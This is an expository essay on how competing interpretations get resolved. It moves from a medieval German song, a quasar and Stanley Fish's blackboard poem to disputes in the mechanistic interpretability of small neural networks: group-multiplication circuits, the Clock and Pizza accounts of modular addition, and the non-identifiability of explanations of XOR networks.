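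Peter Wapnewski thought that the stanza about the heath belongs after the girl has accepted the garland, and that she speaks it, returning the man's compliment and inviting him to the heath. He concluded that the song is a pastourelle, a type of poem in which a knight meets a country girl outdoors and they make love. This would mean that Walther had tried to introduce the form into Germany. Gerhard Hahn kept the stanza where it was and gave it to the man, who is improving on his first offer. Hahn also objected that other pastourelles stress the couple's difference in rank and that dances and dreams don't belong to the type. Stegmüller thought that scholars could answer each argument for one reading with an argument for the other, even after comparing the song with the rest of Walther's work and with other medieval lyrics.

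The astronomical object was 3C 273, one of the first quasars, discovered in 1963. Quasars looked like faint stars but emitted strong radio waves, and the lines in their light seemed to match no known element until astronomers recognized them as hydrogen lines shifted far towards the red. The shift seemed to have two possible explanations. Either the light had lost energy escaping very strong gravity, or the quasar was moving away from us at enormous speed.

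If strong gravity were the explanation, the quasar would be a neutron star about ten kilometres across. To look as bright as it does, it would have to lie within 0.3 light years, so close that Kepler should have noticed its effect on the planets' orbits. Its position in the sky also stays the same as the earth goes round the sun, which puts it at least 6,000 light years away. If high speed were the explanation, the quasar would be about two billion light years away and would have to outshine whole galaxies to be visible. But its brightness changes within days, and an object can't brighten as a whole faster than light can cross it, so it could be only a few light days wide. When Stegmüller wrote, he thought both explanations faced difficulties, like the two readings of the song.

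Stegmüller first suggested that astronomers at least know what their data are. For comparison, he described two people who disagree about whether a coin is fair but can agree on the record of tosses and, separately, on the assumption that the tosses are independent. In astronomy, the data are the lines in the instrument, and the background knowledge consists of general laws. Scholars of the song have no such division. Their data might be three documents, three pieces of writing from about 1300, three copies of a poem by Walther, or three copies whose last two stanzas are in the wrong order. Stegmüller thought any choice between these would be arbitrary. After years of work, an expert may see so much in the manuscripts that the disputed reading appears to be part of the data.

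Stegmüller then withdrew the contrast. Astronomers know about neutron stars partly because Chinese observers recorded an exploding star in 1054, so their background knowledge includes particular historical events as well as laws. Scholars who suspected a forgery would also need to know about the chemistry of ink. An experienced astronomer who looked at the shifted lines might report that the object is more than 6,000 light years away, treating a conclusion as an observation. Stegmüller concluded that the difficulty can arise in every science, though to different degrees.

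He proposes that two people who disagree remove their contested beliefs from the data until only what they both accept remains. They can then exchange information and argue about the rest. They may still disagree about how strongly the evidence supports a hypothesis, and a cautious scholar may never satisfy a bold one. But Stegmüller thought that new knowledge could in principle resolve any such dispute. The quasar case supports his view. Astronomers have since established that 3C 273 is about two billion light years away and that its light comes from hot gas around a giant black hole, which explains how something so small can be so bright.

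The dispute about the song also changed when Hinz (2008), in *Zu den Deutungen von Walther von der Vogelweides Lied von der Traumliebe*, went back to the manuscripts. All three begin the stanza about the heath with the word "Frowe", or "lady". If the speaker is addressing a lady, the girl isn't speaking and Wapnewski is wrong. Editors had removed the word because it seemed to spoil the metre, and Stegmüller printed a text without it. His example therefore illustrated his point better than he knew, because the data he took both scholars to share already contained an editorial decision in Wapnewski's favour.

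The word "Frowe" could be a copyist's note that a lady is speaking, which would support Wapnewski. Hinz replies that such notes in other manuscripts use "she" or "he". He adds that in the two Heidelberg manuscripts the line with "Frowe" has the same number of syllables as the line it rhymes with. This metrical argument is weaker than he suggests, since most of the other stanzas open with a line that is a syllable or two shorter, and an editor could suspect both lines. But the burden of proof has shifted to those who want to delete a word that all three manuscripts contain.

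Hinz also rejects Hahn's reading. The girl takes what the man has offered, but the flowers on the heath are still unpicked, so she can only be accepting the first garland. He concludes that the man only imagines the second offer, either silently at the dance or in his dream, much as Carl von Kraus had argued in 1935. Kellner, in *Nement frowe disen cranz*, also thinks the song shows how a lover's imagination transforms a courtly dance. Hinz admits that some questions remain open, such as whether the man is looking for the same girl or one like her.

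### Six names on a blackboard

The American critic Stanley Fish thought that stripping beliefs out of the data would never reveal anything readers had not put there. His best-known evidence, in *Is There a Text in This Class?* (1980), comes from two courses he taught on the same morning in the summer of 1971. For the first class, he had written a reading assignment on the blackboard as a column of linguists' surnames: Jacobs-Rosenbaum, Levin, Thorne, Hayes and Ohman, with a question mark after the last because he wasn't sure how to spell it. Before the second class, on seventeenth-century English religious poetry, he drew a frame around the names and wrote "p. 43" above them. He told the students it was a religious poem and asked them to interpret it.

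They did so readily. One student said the names formed a cross or an altar. The students connected Jacobs with Jacob's ladder, by which people ascend to heaven, and Rosenbaum, German for "rose tree", with the Virgin Mary, the rose without thorns. They read Thorne as the crown of thorns, Levin as the priestly tribe of Levi, and Ohman as "omen", "oh man" or "amen". Someone counted the letters and found that S, O and N were the most common. Fish reports repeating the exercise at nine or ten universities in three countries with the same result, even when the participants knew they were looking at an assignment.

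Fish inferred that the students knew what to look for in a poem and produced its features by looking for them, rather than recognising the poem by features it already had. To the objection that the names were really an assignment, he replied that seeing an assignment also takes training, and that someone who knew nothing of classrooms would not see one. He attributes this training to interpretive communities, groups of readers who share strategies for reading. Members of a community agree because they produce the same text, and they disagree with members of other communities, who produce different ones. Fish denies that this lets individuals read as they please, since their strategies come from the community.

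Fish argues that critics need a reading of a poem before its words can count as evidence for that reading. Kathleen Raine and Hirsch disagreed about whether the tiger in William Blake's "The Tyger" is evil, and both cited the word "forests" as evidence. Raine took it to mean the fallen natural world, whereas Hirsch thought of tall, straight trees and an orderly creation.

The classroom exercise is good evidence that trained readers can find a coherent meaning in almost anything if someone with authority tells them it is there. It is much weaker evidence that no reading could be wrong. Fish had written the names as a reading assignment for one class, and the other class believed something false about where they came from. A trained reader can still mistake an assignment for a poem, even if it may take training to recognise an assignment.

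The names also limited what the students could do. They needed "Jacobs" for the ladder and "Thorne" for the crown, and Fish mentions, but doesn't pursue, that "Hayes" was the hardest name to interpret. If the community's strategies produced everything the students found, every name should have been equally easy. Even if the strategies determine which names are easy, as Fish could reply, two groups with the same strategies and different lists would still get different results, and the difference would have to come from the lists.

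Interpretive communities are also difficult to identify. If Fish infers from two critics' disagreement that they belong to different communities, the communities do not explain the disagreement. He accepts that there is no independent proof of membership, only a nod of recognition from a fellow member, and tells his readers that they will agree with him only if they already do. His position is consistent, but it gives people outside his community no reason to believe him.

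### Do readings accumulate?

On Føllesdal's view, readings can accumulate much as scientific hypotheses do. A critic who studies the Strange Passenger today already has a list of readings and the details that count against each, and Ibsen's letter bears on one of these readings no matter who cites it. The critic can build on the readings that have survived instead of starting again from the play alone.

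According to Ricoeur, critics can show that one reading is less probable than another, and later critics can build on that argument, but a new guess about which passages are central may reopen the question. He thinks critics can always seek agreement, even if they never reach it.

According to Stegmüller, knowledge accumulates when two scholars pool what each knows and when conclusions that nobody disputes any longer become data for the next question. Astronomers could not work if they had to argue for the laws of light each time they looked at a spectrum. The missing "Frowe" shows the danger of treating conclusions as data. An editor's conclusion had become part of the printed text, and scholars who relied on that text adopted the conclusion without seeing the argument for it. They could correct it because the manuscripts still existed and somebody checked them.

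Fish thinks readings can build on one another only while critics share assumptions. When the assumptions change, he thinks, critics get a different text rather than a better view of the old one. Yet he accepts that a discovery can change which readings are acceptable. His example is the absurd suggestion that William Faulkner's "A Rose for Emily", a story set in the American South, is about Eskimos. If somebody found a letter in which Faulkner said he believed himself to be an Eskimo changeling, Fish says, critics would start to find Eskimo meanings in the story. He would add that the letter counts as evidence only because critics already accept that an author's beliefs matter. But the letter could still surprise those critics and lead them to revise their readings, which is the kind of correction Føllesdal and Stegmüller had in mind.

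## What happened when researchers explained the same small networks differently?

Researchers can run a small neural network on every possible input and inspect every number in it, yet they have explained the same small networks in different ways. Two of these disputes are well documented. One is about networks that combine the elements of a mathematical group, and a third account largely settled it. The other is about networks that add numbers as on a clock face, and researchers still disagree about whether these networks use one algorithm or two.

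### Matrices or cosets?

A group is a set with a rule for combining any two of its elements to get an element of the same set. The result doesn't depend on how we bracket a longer sequence, one element leaves every element it is combined with unchanged, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. One example is S5, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. To combine two rearrangements x and y into xy, we carry out y first and then x. Usually, xy and yx are different.

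Several teams trained networks to take two elements of a group and output their combination. The group S5, which consists of the permutations of five objects, has 14,400 such pairs. A network that sees fewer than half of them in training can learn to answer the rest, so it must have learned something about the group's structure.

These networks have a single layer of neurons. Each neuron has three tables of 120 numbers: l for the first input, r for the second, and u for the possible answers. The neuron adds l(x) to r(y) and replaces a negative sum with zero, an operation known as ReLU. It then multiplies the result by u(z) to get its contribution to the score of each answer z. The network outputs the answer with the highest total:

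score(z) = bias(z) + Σ u(z) × ReLU(l(x) + r(y))

The sum is over the neurons, and the bias is a fixed number for each answer. To explain such a network, researchers have to find a pattern in the tables and show why it produces the right answer.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, found a pattern based on matrices. A matrix is a grid of numbers that transforms one list of numbers into another. A representation assigns a matrix to each element of a group so that multiplying the matrices of x and y gives the matrix of xy. For S5, we can use five-by-five matrices that reorder a list of five numbers. Reordering a list never changes its average, so we can set the average aside and keep only the deviations from it. The deviations form a four-dimensional space that doesn't split any further. The matrices that act on this space form an irreducible representation, called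 the "standard" representation. S5 has seven irreducible representations in all.

Chughtai and colleagues noticed that each neuron's tables combine the matrix entries of a single irreducible representation, ρ. They proposed that the network turns the inputs x and y into the matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y), multiplies them to get ρ(xy), and scores each answer z by the trace of ρ(xyz⁻¹). The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and z⁻¹ is the inverse of z. If z is right, xyz⁻¹ leaves every object in place. For the standard representation, the trace is one less than the number of objects left in place, so the right answer scores 4 and no wrong answer scores more than 2. *Math for AI safety* (2026) distinguishes the claim that the algorithm gives the right answer, which mathematicians can prove, from the claim that trained networks use it, which only experiments can show.

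In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied the same model and task but described a different algorithm. A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group, such as the 24 rearrangements in S5 that leave object 1 in place. Its cosets divide the whole group into batches of equal size, in this case five batches of 24, one for each place object 1 can go. Stander and colleagues observed that a neuron's input tables are nearly constant within each batch.

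In their account, each neuron corresponds to one batch of answers, such as those that send object 1 to place 3. When the right answer is in the batch, the neuron's two inputs cancel and it doesn't fire. When the right answer is outside the batch, the neuron can fire, which lowers the scores of the answers in the batch relative to the rest. With enough of these neurons, every answer except the right one has its score lowered.

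The two papers explain the same behaviour at the same level of description with different algorithms, so their explanations are incompatible in Méloux and colleagues' sense. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) also treat them as incompatible, describing the coset paper as refuting the claim that networks solve all group tasks with the matrix algorithm.

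### A structure that both papers missed

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, looked more closely at which combinations of matrix entries the neurons use. They found that the network uses what they call a ρ-set, a finite set of points that the matrices of ρ only rearrange. For the standard representation of S5, it consists of five evenly spaced points, one for each object. For S4, the group of rearrangements of four objects, the points can be the corners of a tetrahedron. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of points, and a complete circuit has a neuron for every pair.

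In the five-point case, we can give the five objects the values 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2. For each pair of objects i and j, one neuron checks whether xy sends i to j. Its first table holds the value of the object that x sends to j, and its second holds minus the value of the object that y sends i to. If xy sends i to j, these are the same object and the two entries sum to zero. Otherwise the sum is positive or negative. When it is positive, the neuron subtracts it from the score of every answer that sends i to j.

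If y swaps objects 1 and 2, and x swaps objects 2 and 3, then xy sends 1 to 3, 2 to 1, and 3 to 2. The five neurons that could lower this answer's score all output zero, so it loses no points. The wrong answer that leaves everything in place loses two. The neuron for "1 to 1" computes 2 − 1 = 1 and takes off one point. The neuron for "2 to 2" computes 0 − 2 = −2, which is negative, so it outputs zero. The neuron for "3 to 3" computes 1 − 0 = 1 and takes off another point, for a score of −2. Every wrong answer loses points because its five differences add up to zero but are never all zero, so at least one is positive.

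The general formula for the circuit is

score(z) = −Σ bᵀρ(z)b′ × ReLU(bᵀρ(x)a − aᵀρ(y)b′)

where b and b′ run over the points of the ρ-set, a is a fixed vector that plays the part of the five values, and each product such as bᵀρ(x)a is a single number.

Wu and colleagues prove that a table fits this pattern exactly when it has both properties that the earlier papers reported. It must combine the matrix entries of one irreducible representation and be constant on cosets. Neither property is enough alone. The trace of the standard representation has the first property, but it reaches its maximum only at the rearrangement that changes nothing, so it can't be constant on cosets. A table that holds 1 for every rearrangement that leaves object 1 in place and 0 for the rest is constant on cosets, but it mixes the standard representation with the "trivial" one, which assigns the number 1 to every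 rearrangement.

So for a single table, the new pattern adds nothing to the two old ones combined. Wu and colleagues add an account of how a neuron's three tables depend on one another and how the computation is split across neurons. They also show what remains of the matrix algorithm. The score in their circuit depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which is the identity element exactly when z is the correct answer, and they rewrite the score as a comparison between the matrix of x⁻¹zy⁻¹ and a fixed matrix. If the fixed matrix were the identity matrix, the score would be the trace that Chughtai and colleagues proposed. In the trained networks, the fixed matrix depends on the values in a instead.

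The new account also explains why networks learn the standard representation of S5 much more often than another called "sign-standard", which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues because both have four dimensions. Sign-standard multiplies the standard matrices by −1 for every rearrangement that takes an odd number of swaps. The smallest ρ-set for the standard representation has five points. The factor of −1 sends each of them to the opposite side, so the smallest ρ-set for sign-standard has ten. A complete circuit for sign-standard therefore needs 10² = 100 of the network's 128 neurons, compared with 5² = 25 for the standard representation. Across the representations of S5, the order in which networks favour them matches the size of the smallest ρ-set, not the dimension. Wu and colleagues explained this pattern after others had reported it, which is usually weaker evidence than predicting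 it. But the sizes of the sets follow from group theory, so Wu and colleagues could not have adjusted them to fit the pattern.

Later papers proved parts of this picture for simplified networks. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) showed that two-layer networks which start from very small weights learn to combine group elements one irreducible representation at a time. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proved that training drives each neuron towards a single irreducible representation, and that the neuron's output table comes to depend on its two input tables in a way that closely matches what Wu and colleagues had observed. The theorem applies to networks that square each neuron's sum instead of using ReLU and that are trained on the whole multiplication table. It doesn't establish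 that the points form a ρ-set.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues wanted to test their explanation in a way that didn't depend on people finding it convincing. They used compact proofs, which Jason Gross and colleagues had introduced earlier in 2024. These proofs rest on the idea that someone who understands a network should be able to guarantee its accuracy without trying every input.

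The guarantee comes from a program that takes the network's weights and a proposed explanation and returns a lower bound, a percentage that the accuracy can't fall below. The bound has to hold even if the explanation is false. A program could always return 0 per cent, but this bound, which researchers call vacuous, would be correct and useless. It could also find the exact accuracy by running the network on all 14,400 pairs, but this brute-force check requires no understanding of the network. An explanation is useful if it lets the program prove a high bound in less time than the brute-force check takes.

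The program first builds an idealised network whose tables follow the proposed pattern exactly. It then computes this network's margin, the gap between the score of the right answer and that of the best wrong answer. Under the ρ-set account the margin is the same for every pair of inputs, so one run is enough to find it. Next, the program compares the real tables with the idealised ones and calculates how much the differences could reduce the margin for each pair. Finally, it counts the pairs for which the margin is larger than the possible reduction. For instance, if the idealised network scores the right answer ten points above the best wrong one, and the real network's imperfections can reduce that gap by at most seven, the real network must also be right.

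Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5 from different random starting points. The program based on cosets returned a bound of 0 per cent for all of them. The one based on ρ-sets returned an average bound of 50.4 per cent, but this average is misleading because the bound was close to 100 per cent for about half of the networks and 0 for most of the others. The ρ-set program took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force.

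They examined the networks with poor bounds and found that many did not fit the explanation. In some, the values in *a* varied from neuron to neuron. Others had no neurons for some pairs of points. The remaining 55 per cent of the networks had neither fault, and their average bound was 91.7 per cent.

The higher figure partly reflects how the researchers sorted the networks, since they found these faults by looking at failures. But they sorted the networks by weights, not bounds, and those with varying values also tended to have larger errors and weights, as if training had got stuck at a poor solution. The 0.75 seconds overstates the time saved because it does not include finding the explanation. For each network, the researchers ran an automated search several times and kept the version that gave the best bound.

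Among networks trained on other groups, the explanation did not fit 48 per cent of those trained on S4, or 78 per cent of those trained on A5, the 60 rearrangements of five objects that take an even number of swaps. All 100 of the S5 networks had both of the properties that the earlier papers reported. The new explanation therefore covers fewer networks than the older observations do, but it explains more about them.

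A vacuous bound does not show that an explanation is false. Wherever the ρ-set account holds, the tables are constant on cosets, so the coset observation is true even of the networks for which the coset program returned zero. But Stander and colleagues left a good deal unspecified, such as how large a neuron's response is when it fires and what the bias does, and the program has to use the worst case for everything an explanation leaves unspecified. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that turning an informal explanation into a program took judgement, and that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been harsher than necessary. Even their own explanation gave no useful bound on the size of the network's errors, as opposed to their number.

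### Experiments that both sides would pass

Stander and colleagues had tested the coset account with several interventions. They swapped the tables for the first and second inputs, reversed the signs of one or both, replaced ReLU with the absolute value, and added random noise to the activations. The results all agreed with the account.

Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on networks that add modulo 53, where sums wrap round after 53 numbers. Because 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups apart from itself and the single element 0, so its networks can't be using cosets. The interventions still changed performance in the same direction as in the S5 networks. Exchanging the two tables reduced accuracy to about 4 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for S5. Reversing the sign of one table reduced accuracy to zero in both kinds of network, and reversing both signs did no harm. The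 absolute-value intervention made both kinds more confident in the right answer.

These interventions could have counted against the coset account, but their results gave it little support because networks with a different algorithm passed them too. Researchers made progress in the group dispute by looking for details that neither explanation had mentioned, then checking how much of the network's accuracy those details could account for. Lan and colleagues also concluded from the dispute that the field needs auditing.

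### The Clock and the Pizza

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to do it with 59 numbers instead of 12 and concluded that similar networks can learn quite different algorithms.

Both algorithms begin by placing the numbers round a circle. On an ordinary clock, the number a sits at an angle of 30a degrees. A network can also use circles with a different frequency k, on which consecutive numbers are k places apart. If there are n numbers, a sits at the angle wa, where w = 360k/n degrees.

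In the Clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had described earlier in 2023, the network adds the two angles. For 10 + 3, it adds 300 and 90 degrees to get 390, which is the same direction as 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock. It scores each answer c by

Clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

This equals 1 for the right answer and less for the others. But the network stores angles as pairs of coordinates, so it has to multiply coordinates of a by coordinates of b to find the coordinates of the sum. Attention heads can do this multiplication because the weights they give to positions depend on the input.

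In the Pizza algorithm, the network takes the midpoint of the two points, which requires only addition. For 10 and 3, the midpoint lies in the direction of 15 degrees, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the rim. Doubling the angle gives 30 degrees, so the answer is again 1. For 7 and 6, which also add up to 1, the midpoint lies close to the rim at 195 degrees, and doubling this gives 390. Pairs with the same answer always have their midpoints on one line through the centre, and the regions around these lines look like slices of a pizza. The score is

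Pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the distance from the centre to the midpoint. For 7 + 6, the right answer scores 0.97 and its neighbour, 2, scores 0.84. For 10 + 3, the scores are only 0.26 and 0.22. The Clock gives scores of 1 and 0.87 in both cases. For 10 + 4, the two numbers are opposite each other, so the midpoint is the centre and the Pizza gives every answer a score of zero. A Pizza network therefore needs several circles, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another.

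Zhong and colleagues compared a network with ordinary attention to one whose attention heads gave every position the same weight. They measured how much the score of the right answer depended on the difference a − b, on a scale from 0 (complete dependence) to 1 (none). The value was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the ordinary one. When they removed all but one circle from each network, the constant-attention network failed completely at certain differences between a and b, as expected of the Pizza algorithm, while the ordinary network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. When they varied how much of the attention a network kept, they saw a fairly sharp change from Pizza to Clock, and they suggested that some networks might combine the two.

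The two explanations did not yet contradict each other, because they were about different networks. They also did not cover many other networks. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained passed their rather strict test for circles. They found lines and more complicated curves in others, and left these for later analysis. Yet Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Neural Collapse*, call the circular arrangement a "robust empirical regularity" of research on modular addition and offer a theory of why it forms.

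### A Pizza that looks like a Clock

In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues studied 151 networks with constant attention, which should use the Pizza algorithm. In the network they examined most closely, the Pizza formula explained 86 per cent of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula explained 98 per cent, so anyone who looked only at the scores would have called the network a Clock.

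Yip and colleagues found that each neuron responds mainly to one frequency, but most also respond weakly to twice that frequency. The weak response adds a term proportional to −cos(w(a − b)) × cos(w(a + b − c)) to the scores. When a and b are nearly opposite, −cos(w(a − b)) is close to 1, so this term raises the right answer's score just where the Pizza score shrinks. The network runs the Pizza algorithm but largely corrects its weakness, so its output resembles a Clock's. They confirmed this by splitting ReLU into half of the input plus half of its absolute value. For the scores that come from the absolute value alone, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation and the Clock formula 85 per cent.

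They also explained how the neurons double the angle, a step that Zhong and colleagues had checked only by running every input. Each neuron contributes something like a thin rectangle under a curve, and together the rectangles approximate an integral:

∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

The integral runs over a full circle of angles φ, and each neuron supplies one value of φ. In the main network, the sum over neurons differed from the integral by 3 to 5 per cent. Yip and colleagues also used their explanation to prove upper bounds on this error without running every input, much as compact proofs do, but the bounds were loose, at 48 to 70 per cent.

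*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) gives another reason not to rely on how well a formula fits. On artificial data that follow one formula perfectly, the other still explains 81 per cent of the variation. A researcher who tried only the Clock formula on a pure Pizza network could easily conclude that it was a Clock.

### A template for both algorithms

McCracken and colleagues proposed that the Clock, the Pizza and the coset circuits are versions of one more abstract algorithm. They based this algorithm on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The numbers that meet the first condition are 3, 10, 17 and so on, and those that meet the second are 10, 23, 36 and so on. Each of these lists is a coset, and 10 is the only number in both.

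This doesn't work directly for a prime number such as 59, which has no factors besides 1 and itself. McCracken and colleagues therefore define an approximate coset as a set of numbers close together on one of the network's circles. For example, suppose the right answer to an addition modulo 11 is 0. A wave of frequency 4 that peaks at 0 is positive at 0, 3, 5, 6 and 8, and a wave of frequency 5 that peaks at 0 is positive at 0, 2, 4, 7 and 9. Only 0 is on both lists. In the proposed algorithm, neurons of a few different frequencies each respond when the answer is in a certain approximate coset, and the network adds up their contributions.

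The account predicts how many frequencies a network needs. McCracken and colleagues prove that this number grows only with the logarithm of n. For n = 59, their inequality implies that four random frequencies have at least an even chance of separating the right answer from every wrong one by more than 0.4, on a scale where the right answer scores 4. Most of the networks that Yip and colleagues trained had close to that number, with three to five main frequencies. McCracken and colleagues also counted frequencies in Clock, Pizza and simpler networks for many values of n, and a logarithmic curve fitted the counts for all three types well.

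The account is substantive, then, but it doesn't settle whether a network multiplies coordinates or averages points. McCracken and colleagues compare their template to a search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures, and they accept that Clock and Pizza circuits may compute the same features in very different ways. If so, the disagreement is still about how networks compute those features, which is where Zhong and colleagues had placed it.

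### One representation or two?

Seven months later, much the same team made a stronger claim in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They argued that networks with ordinary attention and networks with constant attention use the same algorithm, through equivalent representations, and that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". They wanted to defend the universality hypothesis, which holds that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits. Zhong and colleagues' two algorithms had seemed a clear exception to it.

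For each pair (a, b), they took the inputs to all the neurons of one frequency, just before ReLU, and treated them as the coordinates of a point. The points for all the pairs form a shape. A Clock should produce a circle, because it depends only on the sum a + b. A Pizza should produce a filled disc, because midpoints lie at different distances from the centre. A network that keeps its two inputs separate should produce a torus, the surface of a ring, with one direction for a and another for b.

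The researchers downloaded the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, so the dispute was now about the same weights. Both networks produced a disc. The researchers then trained hundreds of networks and recorded which pair of inputs each neuron responded to most strongly. They measured the statistical distance between the resulting distributions. The distributions for networks with ordinary and constant attention were 0.03 apart, but each was between 0.17 and 0.20 from the distribution for networks that keep the inputs separate.

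This is good evidence that ordinary attention does not produce a pure Clock, but weaker evidence that the two kinds of network work in the same way. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues applied one of Zhong and colleagues' tests, which measures whether small changes to a and to b have the same effect on the scores, the distance between the two kinds was 0.78. They argue that this test only detects whether neurons respond to the two inputs at matching angles, and that neither of the earlier tests separates the two kinds of network in every case. They also report that some neurons in the ordinary-attention networks contain a term that depends on the sum of the inputs, which they attribute to attention acting as a weak form of multiplication. The Clock requires multiplication and the Pizza has none, so these networks may be Pizzas with some Clock mixed in, much like the hybrids that Zhong and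 colleagues had suggested.

Their theorem shows that the shape must be a disc or a torus, but it assumes that each neuron's input is a wave in a plus a wave in b. A Clock multiplies before this stage, so the assumption already excludes it. The case against the Clock therefore depends on how well real neurons fit the assumption, which experiments have to test.

Whether these networks use the same algorithm also depends on what counts as the same. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat the disc and the torus as one class, because a disc is a flattened torus. In an appendix they suggest that all of these networks compute one map, from a torus of input pairs to a circle of answers, through "different intermediate representations". But a Clock would compute this map too, as must any network that places its inputs on circles and adds them correctly. The disagreement disappears at that level because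 the description covers only the problem the networks solve, not the intermediate steps that Zhong and colleagues were arguing about.

The dispute over group networks ended differently. Wu and colleagues kept to the neurons' tables instead of looking for a level at which matrices and cosets are equivalent. They showed that both earlier observations were true of the tables, and added details that explained which representations networks prefer and supported a guarantee of accuracy. Their account could also fail, and it did for nearly half of the S5 networks. The remainder template can fail too, for example if networks turned out to need many more frequencies, but no such failure would settle whether networks multiply or average. Whether an abstract account and a detailed one can both be correct is a separate question about explanation in general.

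Researchers still distinguish Clocks from Pizzas. In November 2026, *Grokking Can Be Steered* used Zhong and colleagues' measure of dependence on a − b to check for Pizzas. Every network it examined scored between 0.976 and 0.990, even further from the Pizza end of the scale than the original Clock. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues did not repeat the experiment in which Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from the ordinary-attention network. That network still worked equally well at every difference, although a pure Pizza should have failed at some of them. Researchers could test the mixed explanation by removing from these networks only the terms that depend on multiplication. If the networks then began to fail when a and b are nearly opposite, that would show that they rely on the Clock part for those inputs.

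## How many explanations of one network can pass the same test?

The disputes over group networks and modular addition each involved only a few explanations, because only a few teams had proposed one. Méloux and colleagues wanted to know how many explanations exist. They trained networks so small that a program could list every candidate explanation of certain kinds and check each one against the criteria that interpretability researchers normally use. Non-identifiability means that a fixed set of criteria accepts two or more incompatible explanations. The term comes from statistics, where a model is identifiable if data could in principle determine a single value for each of its parameters.

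### The explanations of an XOR network

The worked example is a network that computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network has two inputs, two layers of three neurons each, and one output. Simpler logic gates can produce XOR in many ways. One way is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether the inputs are equal and reverse the result. To explain the network, a researcher has to say which gates it uses and which neurons act as those gates.

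Some researchers find a circuit first and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues used this strategy in a program that went through every possible circuit in a network and ran each one with the rest of the network deleted. It found 85 circuits that still gave the right answer to every input. The program then searched for ways to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. It divided the neuron's activations into "off" and "on" and looked for a gate that would turn the states of the preceding neurons into that neuron's state. It found an average of 535.8 complete interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in all.

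Other researchers choose an algorithm first and try to locate it in the network. They assign the algorithm's intermediate steps to groups of neurons and test this placement with interchange interventions. For the XOR network, the program tried only two algorithms and accepted a placement only if the network's behavior matched the algorithm's on every intervention. Both algorithms passed, with a total of 159 accepted placements.

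One neuron can be read as different logic gates, depending on where we draw the line between "off" and "on". Méloux and colleagues list every reading of one circuit in a second network of the same size. A neuron in this circuit's second layer has its lowest activation when both inputs are 1, a higher one when both are 0, and its highest when the inputs differ. If the line is at 0.777, the neuron is on unless both inputs are 1, and the output neuron still has to finish computing XOR. If the line is at 0.987, the neuron is on only when the inputs differ, so it has already computed XOR. Both readings meet the criterion, even though they place the network's answer at different points in the circuit.

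Some of the other differences are less substantial. This circuit's 24 readings fall into six groups of four. The four readings in a group agree on every neuron's state for every input, and differ only in what a gate would do with a combination of states that never occurs. For example, suppose one neuron is on for "not both" and another for "neither". The second can't be on while the first is off, so it doesn't matter whether the next neuron computes "either of these is on" or just copies the first. An experimenter could tell these readings apart by patching the two neurons with values from different runs to create the missing combination, but the circuit-first strategy doesn't require such a test.

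In this second network, the circuit-first search found 59 circuits and 114,230 readings. The algorithm-first search tried 56 formulas for XOR and accepted four of them, in 12 placements. The two totals count different things, but requiring the interventions to match probably removes a lot of candidates. Even some of the 12 placements are near-duplicates. One formula uses "at least one" and "not both", while another uses "neither" and "both" on the same pair of neurons, so they differ only in which state is labeled 1. The totals therefore exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. They also omit some explanations, because the circuit-first search didn't consider gates that several neurons carry out together.

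### What changes the number of explanations

Méloux and colleagues then varied the width of the two hidden layers from two neurons to five. The median rose from 38 readings to 910,000 in the circuit-first search, and from 8 placements to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one reading, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one placement. The reading counts are lower bounds because the program skipped circuits that used more than 70 per cent of the network. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* also reports that small networks have more equivalent circuits when their hidden layers are wider.

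Networks that learned several gates at once had fewer explanations for each gate. Méloux and colleagues expected this, since a network learning more tasks should have less spare capacity. The number fell significantly up to four gates and then levelled off. A language model is much wider than these networks but also learns far more tasks. Width and number of tasks have opposite effects on the number of explanations, and results from small networks don't show which effect is larger in a language model.

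Méloux and colleagues also tried one larger network, which they trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could enumerate circuits only in its last few layers, where they found 3,209 that passed. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209 valid circuits.

Preferring the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation in Méloux and colleagues' experiments, and they ask why anyone should reject a quite different explanation because it has one more node. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness* finds only a weak link between uniqueness and training methods that push a network to use fewer connections.

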